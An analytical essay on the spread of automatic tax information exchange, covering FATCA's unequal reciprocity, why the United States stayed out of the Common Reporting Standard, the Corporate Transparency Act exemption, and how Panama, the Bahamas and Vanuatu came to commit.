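The Global Forum tried to correct this by checking what countries did with their agreements. At its meeting in Mexico in September 2009, it reorganised itself to put OECD members and offshore centres on an equal footing, and planned to review all its members' laws and then their practice. The first 18 reviews began in March 2010 and included those of Germany, Canada and Australia as well as Jersey, Panama and the Cayman Islands.

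### From requests to automatic exchange

Belgium gave up its exemption and began automatic exchange under the Savings Directive in 2010. Luxembourg and Austria kept theirs for longer, then changed course because of a US law. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by US taxpayers and penalises those that refuse.

Hakelberg argues that FATCA created a legal problem for Luxembourg and Austria inside the EU. A 2011 directive on tax co-operation contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which required a member that co-operated more closely with an outside country to offer the same to other members. If Luxembourg sent Washington the names of American depositors, Germany could demand the names of German ones. Luxembourg and Austria feared that the European Court of Justice would enforce the clause.

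On 9 April 2013 the finance ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain announced that they were working with the United States on a shared system of automatic exchange modelled on FATCA, and called on members to apply the clause. Juncker gave way the next day, agreeing that from January 2015 Luxembourg would report interest paid to residents of other EU states.

*Luxembourg plans FATCA-style tax info* (Battersby, 2013) quotes Juncker as telling parliament that Luxembourg would share information because "the Americans do not leave us a choice", not because of European pressure. He also denied giving in to Germany, according to The Independent's *Luxembourg 'not caving in' as it agrees to share information*. His explanation needs some caution, because it was easier for a small EU member to say it had yielded to the United States than to Germany.

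His finance ministry was more guarded. The Luxembourg government's *Introducing Automatic Exchange of Information in Luxembourg* (2013) cited FATCA and the failure of "Rubik", an agreement under which Swiss banks would have taxed German clients without naming them. The ministry still considered withholding tax "a most effective instrument". It also complained that the EU had never taken proper account of the level playing field when planning talks with financial centres outside the bloc.

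Luxembourg therefore kept a condition for everything beyond interest, but asked for less each time:

| Date | What Luxembourg accepted | What it still wanted from others |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Automatic reports on interest from 2015 | A negotiating mandate aimed at a level playing field |
| May 2013 | That mandate, and automatic exchange with the United States under FATCA | Results from the talks with Switzerland and the four small states, before it would agree to a wider directive |
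| December 2013 | A global standard in principle | The same results |
| Early 2014 | The wider directive, in principle | Confirmation that the talks were heading towards automatic exchange |
| March 2014 | The wider directive | Nothing further |

Pierre Gramegna, Luxembourg's finance minister in December 2013, wanted "the same standard" in all major financial centres so that capital would not leave the EU (the Luxembourg government's *Le Luxembourg confirme sa position en matière d'échange automatique d'informations* (2013)). The Bahamas had given the same reason in 2002. Austria's finance minister had joined Luxembourg's in May 2013 in demanding a level playing field before they would consent to the wider directive. Both governments gave way in March 2014, according to Hakelberg's *The power politics of international tax co-operation* (2015).

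Switzerland had preferred withholding tax since 1998, but Germany's rejection of Rubik left that policy with little future. In 2015 Switzerland signed an agreement on automatic exchange with the EU. By then the OECD had published its Common Reporting Standard (CRS), global rules for automatic exchange that covered much more than interest. Luxembourg sent its first data under the CRS in 2017, and Austria and Switzerland were taking part by 2018. Luxembourg had given up its exemption, which neither of the events in Article 10 had ended.

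### Did the small centres follow the large ones?

The order of events makes it unlikely that Swiss compliance caused the others to act. Jersey, Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands signed 16 agreements in October 2008, when Switzerland and Luxembourg were still refusing. Singapore, Hong Kong, Andorra and Liechtenstein made their promises before the Swiss announcement, and the Cayman Islands had already arranged to sign seven agreements with Nordic economies on 1 April. These governments may have guessed, but could not have known, that Switzerland would soon give way.

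Competition also makes it hard to explain why the last holdouts committed. Hakelberg describes what economists call the weakest-link problem, in which each centre that opens its records makes secrecy more profitable for the rest, because a lone haven attracts more capital than one among many. By April 2009 only Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay had made no commitment, and in theory they had the most to gain from secrecy. All four committed within days of the list. In the worked example about the Bahamas, a centre in that position commits only if it expects sanctions to cost more than the extra business would bring in.

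It seems more likely that the G20's threat pushed both Switzerland and the Bahamas to act, and that the Swiss promise gave the Bahamas a respectable way to drop its condition, than that the Bahamas was imitating Switzerland. The Bahamas is the best case for imitation because it acted only after Switzerland did. But a government that was mainly afraid of losing clients to Zurich would have waited until Switzerland could answer a request.

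The large centres' giving in may also have mattered in another way. In 2001 the OECD had promised to tie any co-ordinated measures against havens to measures against its own members. Once Switzerland and Luxembourg had accepted the standard and were on the same list, a threat against the Bahamas no longer looked like favouritism. On this reading, parity mattered more because it made the threat easier to carry out than because it affected where clients would take their money.

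Luxembourg's April 2013 decision is stronger evidence for the role of an outside threat, because Switzerland had not yet accepted automatic exchange. Hakelberg used documents and interviewed a Commission official and an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, but no one from the Luxembourg or Austrian governments, so he may understate those governments' worries about Switzerland. Those worries delayed the wider directive by almost a year but did not stop Luxembourg from agreeing to share account holders' names.

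Belgium fits neither explanation well. It began sending names automatically when the G20 had demanded only exchange on request and Luxembourg, its closest competitor, was still withholding tax anonymously. Luxembourg agreed to send names automatically three years later.

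## The United States stays outside automatic exchange

Luxembourg's prime minister said in 2013 that the Americans had left his country no choice but to share account holders' names. The United States has FATCA agreements to receive account data from more than 100 jurisdictions, but it sends much less in return and has not adopted the CRS, the global standard that grew out of FATCA.

### How FATCA makes foreign banks report

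FATCA requires a foreign bank to register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and to find out which of its customers are US persons, including US residents and US citizens living abroad. Each year the bank must report their identities, balances and income. Noked explains in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* (2019) that if a bank refuses, a payer must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it. These duties took effect on 1 July 2014.

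The 30 per cent penalty applies to income from US sources, such as interest and dividends. A foreign bank with $100 million of American bonds paying 4 per cent could lose $1.2 million of its $4 million in yearly interest, even if it had only a few American customers. It could not easily avoid this by routing the income through a compliant bank abroad, because that bank would have to withhold the 30 per cent itself or give the payer the information needed to do so.

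FATCA was a much more credible threat than the OECD's defensive measures, which were optional for each member. It needed no agreement among 30 governments, and it affected foreign banks through the US market, which few of them could do without.

But many banks could not legally comply. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, explained that a foreign fund that sent customers' details directly to the IRS might break its own country's privacy law. The US Treasury dealt with this through intergovernmental agreements. Under a Model 1 agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report directly to the IRS. By 26 June 2019, 92 jurisdictions had signed a Model 1 agreement and 11 a Model 2 agreement, according to Noked.

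The Treasury's template for a two-way agreement, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), shows why governments signed. If the partner country sends the required data and its banks follow the reporting rules, the banks are not subject to the 30 per cent withholding. A bank that seriously breaks the rules has 18 months to correct the problem after the IRS notifies its government. A bank also does not have to close the account of an American who refuses to supply information, as long as the IRS receives the required data about the account.

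The template also contains a limited level playing field. Article 7 entitles a partner to any better terms that the United States gives the banks of another partner with the same obligations. Article 4 lets a partner wait to exchange data until banks that report directly to the IRS have to report similar information. An offshore centre could therefore sign without worrying that a rival would negotiate easier terms later. The Bahamas had wanted this kind of protection in 2002. However, the clauses protected partners only against each other and did not require American banks to report as much as the partners' banks did.

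### What each side sends

The Treasury prepared reciprocal and non-reciprocal versions of the agreement. Schreiber explained in the Journal of Accountancy in 2012 that the reciprocal version was only for countries that had a tax treaty or an information exchange agreement with the United States and could keep the data confidential. The Treasury and the IRS would decide case by case. The non-reciprocal version did not require the United States to send anything.

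Even the reciprocal version has two very different lists of what the governments must exchange:

| Type of account | What a partner's banks report about US persons | What US banks report about the partner's residents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bank deposit | Name, balance and interest | Name and interest, if the interest exceeds $10 a year; no balance |
| Company's bank deposit | Balance and interest, with the names of any US persons who control a non-US company | Nothing |
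| Investment account | Balance, income, and gross proceeds from sales | US dividends and some other US income; no balance or sale proceeds |
| Investment account with no US income | Balance, income, and gross proceeds from sales | Nothing |
| Insurance policy with a cash value | Value and payments to the holder | Some US income; no value |

The missing balances make it harder for a tax authority to tell how much money somebody has. Interest of $400 might come from $10,000 at 4 per cent or from $400,000 at 0.1 per cent. Sale proceeds matter too, because an investor may earn more from rising share prices than from dividends. If a Spanish resident buys shares through a US broker for $200,000 and sells them for $500,000, the agreement does not require the United States to report the sale, but Spain would have to report the $500,000 if an American did the same through a Spanish broker.

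The largest difference is in the treatment of companies and trusts. *Model 1 IGA Annex I* (2014) requires a partner country's banks to identify any US persons who control a foreign company or a trust. For a trust, the banks must check the person who put in the property, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, and the beneficiaries. The main agreement does not require American banks to identify the foreigners who control a company or trust.

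The US Treasury offered to share information that US law already required banks to collect, whereas its partners had to make their banks collect new information. This explains why the lists of information to be exchanged are unequal, but it does not justify leaving them that way, since partner governments had to change their own laws to meet their side of the agreement.

### A promise to seek equal exchange

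In Article 6, the US government acknowledges "the need to achieve equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange" and commits to pursuing new regulations and "advocating and supporting relevant legislation" to reach those levels.

The article gives no date for equal exchange, although on a minor matter it required both governments to have rules in place by 1 January 2017 for collecting the tax numbers of customers with older accounts. Enforcement is also unequal. A partner country's bank that persistently fails to comply faces the 30 per cent withholding, while the agreement relies on US authorities to enforce US law on American banks.

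The Obama administration proposed full reciprocity and Congress rejected it, as Noked noted in 2019. The executive had promised only to seek and support legislation, so it could say that it had kept its word, at least while Obama was in office. Noked's claim that the US government had taken no steps to honour its commitment is therefore a little too harsh, although partners that had expected equal treatment still did not get it.

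The Treasury's promise had a weakness similar to that of the offshore centres' commitment letters. The Bahamas had made its detailed implementation subject to parliamentary approval, and the Treasury also depended on a legislature that had not agreed to anything. But the Treasury's partners had to start sending data in the meantime.

### Why Congress did not adopt the CRS

Adopting the CRS would not have been technically difficult for the United States, because the OECD modelled it on the Model 1 agreement and kept most of FATCA's definitions and procedures. Forty-nine jurisdictions began exchanging data under the CRS in 2017 and another 51 in 2018.

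Domestic law was the obstacle to US participation in automatic exchange. Noked explains that Congress would have to require US banks to identify foreign account holders and the people behind companies and trusts, and to report this information to the IRS. Full reciprocity under FATCA would require the same legislation, so the failure of Obama's proposals affected both reciprocity and participation in automatic exchange.

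The evidence on banks' opposition is thinner. Noked cites the lawyer Peter Cotorceanu for the view that some American institutions may have worried more about losing foreign customers than about the cost of new systems. That is plausible, and offshore centres expressed the same fear in 2002. But we can't tell from this how much the banks influenced Congress, or whether the proposals would have passed without their opposition.

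The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, considered in April 2019 whether the United States should replace FATCA with the CRS and did not recommend doing so. Noked discusses the GAO's three objections in detail.

GAO's most technical objection concerned Americans living abroad. FATCA covers US citizens wherever they live, but the CRS goes by tax residence. GAO therefore thought that if an American living in Paris had a French bank account, France would no longer report it to the IRS. Noked convincingly answers that the CRS lets each country define tax residence in its own law and requires banks to report a person with two tax residences to both countries. The US government already maintains that its citizens are tax residents, and the OECD's handbook accepts this approach. Congress could settle any doubt in the law adopting the CRS.

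Smaller differences would remain. For example, FATCA forms for individuals include the country of birth, which the CRS does not always require. Noked expected other governments to agree to add such details to the CRS, because their banks already collected them for FATCA and would save money if they no longer had to run two systems.

GAO also warned that adoption would impose costs of unknown size on American banks. Noked agreed about the costs, but pointed out that many US institutions already applied the CRS in their overseas operations. The government could have asked them what it cost. Their figures would be only a starting point, because a bank with no foreign branches might have to build a system from scratch.

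GAO's remaining objection was that the IRS would learn nothing new about US taxpayers. Noked conceded this point, which is probably the best explanation of why the United States stayed out of automatic exchange. FATCA already gives the United States the data it wants, so joining would mainly benefit foreign tax authorities, while American banks would pay for it.

As in the Bahamas example, a centre whose rivals have opened their records does best by staying secret unless sanctions are heavy enough. The United States is in a similar position, since it can receive other countries' data without giving up its own foreign customers' privacy. FATCA punishes foreign banks that refuse to report, but *Common Reporting Standard (CRS)* lists the lack of any withholding threat among that standard's weaknesses. Other governments would have to devise their own penalty, as the European Union was reportedly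 considering in 2019.

### What adoption would achieve

The most obvious beneficiaries of US participation in automatic exchange would be countries whose residents hide money in the United States. For accounts that the FATCA agreements leave out, these countries can now get information only on request. Noked points out that GAO did not consider their interests.

Some Americans would also benefit if the United States joined the CRS. GAO found that US citizens abroad had lost access to financial services, partly because FATCA made them expensive for foreign banks to serve. It also concluded that only full adoption of the CRS would remove the burden of running the two systems side by side. *Rethinking the United States’s Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* argues for replacing FATCA with the CRS to create one global system. This would be simpler for banks, but they would still have to identify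 their American customers and might still turn some away.

Noked makes a less familiar argument, from criminal law, that the United States has its own reason to adopt the CRS. In *Pasquantino v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people who scheme to cheat another country out of its taxes can be guilty of wire fraud under US law. Moving the proceeds may then amount to money laundering, so an American bank that holds a foreigner's undeclared money may be handling the proceeds of a crime under US law, although prosecutors would still have to show that the particular client had committed fraud. Automatic exchange would make such crimes harder to commit.

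There are reasonable concerns about the United States joining the CRS. Some governments might leak their residents' financial data or use it against political opponents. The CRS lets a country withhold data from partners without adequate safeguards, and Noked would have the United States use that option. Congress might also hesitate to give up FATCA's withholding penalty because the CRS has no equivalent. It could require American banks to report under the CRS while keeping the penalty for foreign banks that refused to report on Americans.

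The case for adoption is good if other countries' tax revenue matters, and fairly weak if only the IRS's interests do. GAO's objections about citizenship and technical alignment do little to change this, because Congress could solve both problems. The US government had already obtained what it wanted from other countries, and US banks would have borne the costs of reciprocating, so the decision to stay out can be explained without assuming that the United States planned to become a haven.

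### What a foreign saver can still conceal

Suppose a Spanish resident has $1 million in an American bank account paying 4 per cent, and Spain has the reciprocal agreement. If the account is in her own name, Spain should receive her name and the $40,000 of interest. It would not receive the balance, but it would know enough to ask about the account.

If she holds the account through an American company she owns, Spain would normally receive nothing, because the account holder is then a US resident and the agreement does not require the bank to report the company's owner. If she used a Spanish company instead, the bank would not have to report the deposit either, because the American duty to report deposits covers only individuals.

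If a foreign investor held a US investment account in her own name, the United States would report her dividends from American shares, but not the value of the account or what she received when she sold the shares. If the account produced no US income, the United States would not report it at all.

A Spanish resident can also keep an account out of her own name by using a trust, which may hold the investments through an American trustee for her or her children's benefit. A Spanish bank would have to identify and report an American beneficiary, but the reciprocal agreement places no similar duty on an American bank with a Spanish beneficiary. Some US income may still be reportable under other tax rules.

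The saver still owes the same tax in Spain, and a foreigner may have ordinary reasons to use an American company or trust. But if the saver does not declare the income, Spain can rely only on exchange on request, which would not have exposed most of Mathewson's depositors either. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, ranked the United States second in its 2018 index of financial secrecy, behind Switzerland and just ahead of the Cayman Islands, according to International Investment's *US now world’s ‘second-largest tax haven after Switzerland’*.

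### The owners of American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act, an anti-money-laundering law of 2021, required millions of companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who ultimately owned or controlled them. For a time it seemed that the federal government would at least know who owned American companies, instead of leaving those records to Delaware and the other states.

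Beneficial ownership reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act would not have created automatic exchange with foreign tax authorities, but it might have helped the United States answer their requests. Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. Before that deadline, a series of court decisions threw the rules into confusion, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed*. In March 2025, under the new Trump administration, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States.

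FinCEN announced on 11 August 2026 that it was making the exemption permanent, and the final rule took effect three days later. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not where its owner lives. A Delaware company owned by our Spanish saver does not have to report her, but a Spanish company she owns must do so if it registers to do business in Delaware, unless another exemption applies. The rule leaves out American companies with foreign owners, the ones a foreign tax authority would most want to know about.

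FinCEN also plans to delete information that US persons already reported. According to Mondaq, this covers individuals whom FinCEN reasonably believes to be US persons, for instance because they supplied an American passport. Some foreign owners' names may therefore stay in the database, but the records will become less useful because American companies no longer have to correct or update them.

The Corporate Transparency Act itself remains in force. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to it, and the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request on 21 August 2026, arguing in part that the new exemption might have made the case moot. It also acknowledged that a future administration could remove the exemption. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* reported that the Supreme Court had not yet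 acted. A later Treasury could therefore restore ownership reporting under the existing statute, but adopting the CRS would require Congress to pass a new one.

### A partial move on crypto-assets

The United States has been more willing to consider automatic exchange for crypto-assets. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) is the crypto counterpart of the CRS. Businesses such as crypto exchanges report their customers' transactions, and tax authorities send the information to the countries where the customers are tax residents.

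A White House working group recommended in July 2025 that the Treasury and the IRS consider proposing regulations to implement CARF. By November, the United States had joined more than 70 other countries in a statement of support and said it intended to work towards implementation by 2029. Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025) also reported that the Treasury had sent draft regulations to the White House.

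In April 2026, OECD official Paul Hondius was still waiting for the Treasury's proposed rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026). The Treasury does not appear to have published them since. Until final rules take effect, the statement of support does not require any American crypto business to report a foreign customer.

The United States refused the CRS, but EY's (2025) summary of the White House report provides a likely reason for it to join CARF. By taking part, the United States would receive data about Americans' crypto accounts abroad. GAO had seen no such benefit in the CRS because FATCA already supplied the information about bank accounts. The American position is consistent if the government joins an exchange only when it expects to learn something about its own taxpayers.

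Even then, the United States may not adopt CARF in full. The White House report recommended that the new rules impose no additional reporting on decentralised finance, in which people trade through software rather than an ordinary broker. Congress had already overturned reporting rules for some of these services. The Tax Adviser pointed out that such an exemption appears inconsistent with CARF, which covers anyone with control or "sufficient influence" over a trading platform. How much information other countries receive will depend on whether the Treasury makes American businesses report foreign customers on the same terms as foreign businesses report Americans. It did not require this of American banks under FATCA.

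## Small centres join automatic exchange although the United States does not

In 2002 the Bahamas counted every OECD member as a competitor. Under that level-playing-field condition, the American refusal to adopt the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) would have released the Bahamas from exchanging data automatically. It adopted the CRS anyway, as did nearly every other offshore centre. This counts against the claim that the United States weakened the pressure on small centres by staying out, but it isn't conclusive, because a centre can sign late or do very little after signing.

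### The Global Forum's request of 2014

In August 2014 the chair of the Global Forum asked its members to commit to the CRS. The OECD told the G20 that autumn that this meant exchanging information reciprocally with "all interested appropriate partners" and making the first exchanges between September 2017 and the end of 2018. The Forum did not press 26 developing countries without financial centres, because it doubted their capacity.

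In 2009, centres had padded their totals of agreements by choosing partners with few taxpayers. The duty to deal with all interested partners meant that a centre could no longer choose only such partners, although it could still refuse one that was not "appropriate", for example because that partner could not keep the data confidential.

By November, 89 of the 94 jurisdictions in the OECD's table had promised to take part, 55 by 2017 and 34 by 2018. The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man were all in the 2017 group, a year ahead of Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong. The step was smaller for them than it looks, because Britain had already made agreements modelled on FATCA with all six, according to *Evolving Networks*, a paper by Morriss and Ku that is sympathetic to offshore centres. Still, Jersey and Guernsey, which had insisted on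 equal treatment in 2002, now agreed to start reporting before their Swiss rivals.

Five jurisdictions had made no commitment or given no date: Bahrain, the Cook Islands, Nauru, Panama and Vanuatu.

The United States was in none of these groups. The OECD instead covered it in a footnote about FATCA and the American promise to seek equal exchange, and so did not count it as a holdout, although the United States had not promised to adopt the standard. OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2014* (2014) includes the same footnote two pages after stating that jurisdictions adopting the standard "should not be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so". The Forum had adopted the offshore centres' old demand as its own aim, but made an exception for the largest economy.

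### Panama says yes, no and yes

Of the five, Panama had the best-documented stake and perhaps the most to lose. Its banks held $83 billion in deposits in July 2015, more than $36 billion of it from abroad, according to Newsroom Panama's *Varela promises exchange of financial information but*.

On 29 October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed a multilateral competent authority agreement in Berlin. The agreement, which rests on a broader treaty called the Multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, sets out which data governments will exchange under the CRS and when. The next day, Panama's foreign ministry said it would be "premature" to commit because the OECD had not yet defined the standard's scope and methodology. This was a poor reason, since G20 finance ministers had endorsed the standard, with detailed commentaries, in September. The ministry also said that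 Panama needed to avoid "immediate impoverishment", which was probably closer to its real concern. My Panama Lawyer's *Panama will reexamine OECD standard* (2014), a blog post that reproduced the statement, pointed out that the United States had not signed in Berlin either.

President Juan Carlos Varela set out Panama's conditions at the United Nations in September 2015. He said Panama would move towards automatic exchange only "on a bilateral basis", under agreements like the one it had negotiated with the United States. Governments should also be able to ensure that nobody used the exchange to harm "the competitiveness of some countries to the detriment of others". A foreign ministry statement quoted in eprivateclient's *Panama outlines its conditions for automatic exchange of information* said that countries' capacity and the "international geo political environment" also mattered.

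Varela's second condition resembled the level-playing-field condition but was vaguer, since it named no competitors and set no standard they had to meet. The first condition had more practical effect, because a country that negotiates with 90 partners one at a time can delay each agreement and start with the partners whose residents have the least money in its banks. The multilateral agreement let each government choose its partners, as the OECD (2016) explained, so Panama did not need bilateral agreements to keep its data from a government it distrusted.

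The United States may have influenced Panama by example. FATCA had shown that a large country could build automatic exchange entirely from bilateral agreements, and Varela could ask for the same arrangement without seeming to reject transparency. But the comparison did not help him much, because FATCA's partners had to sign on American terms.

In October 2015 Panama assured the other members of the Global Forum that it would implement the CRS and begin exchanges in 2018. The OECD passed this on to G20 leaders in November. By February 2016 Panama had told the Forum that it could not adhere to every part of the standard, and the OECD removed it from the list of committed jurisdictions.

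On 3 April 2016, newspapers began publishing the Panama Papers, documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for clients around the world. In its report to G20 finance ministers that month, the OECD (2016) named Panama and Bahrain as the only two jurisdictions that had refused to commit to automatic exchange. It gave Panama its own annex, where it noted that the Forum had also held back Panama's review for exchange on request for almost five years because of gaps in the country's laws.

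G20 ministers meeting in Washington threatened "defensive measures" against centres that did not commit, according to tralac's *G-20 threatens penalties on tax havens after Panama Papers*. Bahamas Financial Services Board's *G20 Financial Officials on Tax Information Sharing and Financial Transparency* (2016) quotes their call for "all relevant countries", including all financial centres, to adopt the standard without delay. Read literally, that call included the United States, which, as a G20 member, was also party to the threat.

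Panama gave way within days. On 19 April Álvaro Alemán, the minister of the presidency, announced that it would apply the CRS from 2018 on a "bilateral and reciprocal basis", according to EY's *Panama commits to implementing the OECD's Common Reporting Standard as of 2018* (2016). Seven months earlier he had defended a state's right to decide with whom it exchanged information. In *Regarding Panama's commitment to financial transparency*, the vice-president, de Saint Malo de Alvarado, made a looser promise of bilateral exchange "consistent with the goals of" the CRS and did not rule out multilateral arrangements. In May the OECD announced that Panama, Bahrain, Lebanon, Nauru and Vanuatu had committed, bringing the number of committed jurisdictions to 101 (BNamericas' *Panama said to commit to global tax standard*).

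Panama continued to prefer bilateral agreements for another 20 months. It signed the convention in October 2016, but governments must make a further agreement to exchange information automatically under the convention, as EY (2016) noted. Under a decree of February 2017, summarised in Regfollower's *Panama adopts fiscal transparency compliance policy*, Panama still planned to negotiate these agreements bilaterally. It reached one with Mexico and was negotiating with Spain, Italy, Germany and Britain, among others, according to PR Newswire's *Panama and Mexico sign Competent Authorities Automatic Exchange of Tax Information Agreement*. But on 15 January 2018 it signed the multilateral agreement, as Regfollower reported. The government published its list of partners in June, shortly before the first exchanges were due.

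Panama's competitive position changed little between its refusal in February 2016 and its promise in April. The number of committed jurisdictions had risen from 96 to 98, and the United States had still not committed. The leak and the G20's threat were new, but they came too close together for us to separate their effects. The leak may have mattered by itself, because it made a Panamanian company less attractive to clients who wanted to avoid attention. Gian Castillero, an adviser to the foreign ministry, called reputation "the most important asset" of a country offering international services (Newsroom Panama's *Panama enlarges on OECD commitment* (2016)).

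### The Bahamas changes its method

The Bahamas avoided a public quarrel by committing in October 2014. It promised to implement the standard by the end of 2018 "using a bilateral approach", according to The Bahamas Investor. The OECD allowed either a bilateral or a multilateral approach. *Bahamas Targets End of September for AEOI/CRS Legislation Review* (Bahamas Financial Services Board, 2016) explains that the government's tests for a partner included whether it could keep the data confidential and would use it only for the agreed purpose.

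Unlike the 2002 condition, this test depended on how the recipient would treat the data, not on what competitors did. If Germany had good safeguards, the Bahamas could not cite American secrecy to refuse it data.

The Bahamian government gave a less convincing reason for avoiding the multilateral convention. In a September 2016 statement, reproduced in The Bahamas Investor's *Bahamas committed to OECD standard* (2016), the Ministry of Financial Services said that the convention was "more applicable to jurisdictions with a direct taxation regime". But the Cayman Islands and Bermuda had no income tax either, and neither was among the 15 jurisdictions that the OECD had identified in April as staying out of the convention. Negotiating with each country separately would have given the Bahamas more control over the pace. Its law on automatic exchange came into force on 1 January 2017, and the government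 published a list of the countries it intended to negotiate with (Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Automatic Exchange of Information AEOI Legislation* (2017)).

The Bahamas dropped its bilateral plan less than six months later. On 22 June 2017 the Government of The Bahamas (2017) told financial institutions that it had taken "a policy decision" to use the convention on a "non-reciprocal basis", meaning that it would send data without receiving any. A country without an income tax loses little by this. The government also told institutions to collect the required details for all account holders, whether or not their home country was already a partner. A bank would then have the records ready when the government added a partner, and could not ask for more time to identify its customers. The Government of The Bahamas' *Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information (Amendment) Bill,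 2017* (2017) wrote the "multilateral approach" into the law that November.

Local financial firms had accepted the change. AIBT's *Government formally indicates to OECD interest in acceding to Multi-lateral Convention* noted that over 108 countries had taken the same approach, and described it as a way to deal with the risks posed by "non-cooperative jurisdictions". Fifteen years earlier, the industry had wanted to know whether Switzerland and Delaware would move first, but by 2017 it seems to have worried more about its jurisdiction being one of the few left outside.

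### Vanuatu makes another cheap promise

Vanuatu's decision is much less well documented. It had not committed in November 2014 or in the OECD's report of February 2016, but by the April report it had promised to begin exchanges in 2018. International Adviser named Nauru and Vanuatu as the latest to commit. Vanuatu may therefore have decided before the Panama Papers appeared, although the OECD's announcement in May suggests that it gave in at the same time as Panama.

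In April Vanuatu had neither signed the convention nor shown any interest in doing so. The Global Forum was still checking whether Vanuatu's laws were good enough for a review of how it exchanged information on request in practice. Little had followed from Vanuatu's 2003 promise, so the new one was weak evidence of what it would do. It signed the convention in 2018.

The OECD's list of 15 late jurisdictions also included the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada and St Vincent, the four Caribbean centres whose earlier promises reportedly carried a condition about competitors. Their earlier concern with parity did not stop them from committing to the CRS in 2014. It may have slowed the legal steps that followed, but Malaysia and Qatar were also on the list, and small administrations are often slow for more ordinary reasons.

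### The EU list and the American exception

In November 2016, European Union governments added a threat with a deadline by agreeing criteria for a list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions. The criteria covered transparency, fair taxation and measures against profit shifting. The first transparency criterion, 1.1, was automatic exchange under the CRS. The EU did not screen its own members.

The Code of Conduct Group, a committee of member states that ran the process, wrote to governments in June 2017 for information and then told them what to correct. *The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (Council of the European Union, 2018) collects the letters. Andorra, for instance, had to give a "firm commitment at a high political level", with a precise timeline, to remove the problems by 31 December 2018. In return, the group would not recommend listing it. This reversed the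 bargain of 2002, because the centre's promise now had to be firm while the EU kept the right to withdraw its side of the deal. The letter did not release Andorra from its commitment if a competitor failed to reform.

The EU list probably made it harder for Panama and the Bahamas to back out before the last steps, but both governments had already promised to adopt the standard. The EU put Panama on the first list in December 2017 and removed it on 23 January 2018, eight days after Panama signed the multilateral agreement, but the EU's stated objection concerned a preferential tax regime. The Bahamian notice of June 2017 came ten days after the group's first letters, which is very little time for a government to change its legal approach, and the G20 had been asking centres to join the convention for over a year.

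The United States had not committed to the CRS, so it did not meet the EU's criterion on automatic exchange in its ordinary sense. Until 30 June 2019, however, a jurisdiction could pass the EU's transparency test by meeting two of three criteria: automatic exchange, an adequate rating for exchange on request, and participation in the multilateral convention or a sufficiently broad network of equivalent agreements. The Global Forum had rated the United States "largely compliant" on exchange on request, and EU members had tax treaties and other agreements with it. The formal justification was therefore that the United States could pass without meeting the automatic exchange criterion.

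Any small centre could use the same exception, so the rule was neutral on paper. Yet the EU's first list included American Samoa and Guam, two US territories, partly because they did not exchange financial information automatically. This was odd, since the US mainland had also declined to adopt automatic exchange, although the territories, unlike the United States, had also failed other tests and made no commitment to improve.

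The United States stayed off the list after the exception expired. The best argument for this was that every EU member had a FATCA agreement with it, so American banks' data was already flowing automatically to some extent. That argument is fair if the EU wanted only some form of automatic exchange, but the agreements leave out too much to be equivalent to the CRS. A Caribbean government that offered Germany the same partial data would not have met the Global Forum's request.

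### What happened after the signatures

A promise to exchange data automatically says little about a country's record of answering requests. The Global Forum's 2014 report makes it possible to compare the two:

| Jurisdiction | First automatic exchange promised by | Rating for exchange on request, October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 2017 | Largely compliant |
| British Virgin Islands | 2017 | Non-compliant |
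| Luxembourg | 2017 | Non-compliant |
| Seychelles | 2017 | Non-compliant |
| The Bahamas | 2018 | Largely compliant |
| Switzerland | 2018 | None, because of gaps in its laws |
| Marshall Islands | 2018 | None, because of gaps in its laws |
| Panama | No promise | None, because of gaps in its laws |
| Vanuatu | No promise | None, because of gaps in its laws |
| United States | No promise under the CRS | Largely compliant |

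All four jurisdictions with the worst rating (Cyprus was the fourth) had promised to be among the first to exchange information automatically. Some may have hoped an early promise would repair their reputations. The United States had a better rating than Luxembourg and had promised much less.

Most governments followed their promises with laws. In December 2020 the Forum found that the legal frameworks of 88 per cent of the 100 jurisdictions it examined were satisfactory or needed only minor improvement (OECD 2021). Morriss and Ku cite a 2024 OECD count in which 103 of 111 jurisdictions had fully put the requirements into law. Governments exchanged information on 84 million accounts in 2019, worth about €10 trillion, and on 123 million in 2022, worth €12 trillion.

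These figures show that automatic exchange takes place on a large scale, but not how many accounts the banks missed. A bank can send a file on time and still name the wrong person as the owner of a company, and the tax authority that receives the file may have no way of noticing. The Forum therefore also reviews whether governments check their banks and penalise bad reporting. It had only begun these reviews when the OECD reported in early 2021. In 2022 the Forum gave the Cayman Islands its highest rating for effectiveness.

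An American trust or company is an obvious substitute for a Cayman one, so if American secrecy had discouraged small centres from doing the work properly, we might expect the Cayman Islands to have performed poorly. Instead, they received a good rating. One good rating can't rule out the effect elsewhere, and the Cayman Islands had more money to spend on supervision than Vanuatu did. But the reviews provide no clear evidence that centres performed badly because the United States did not take part. They also have no comparison group, since every centre faced the same American policy.

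Panama had more trouble with its older duty to exchange information on request. In February 2020 the EU put it back on its tax blacklist because its rating for this was too low. Panama had already joined automatic exchange by then, so the EU was willing to penalise even a centre that had joined.

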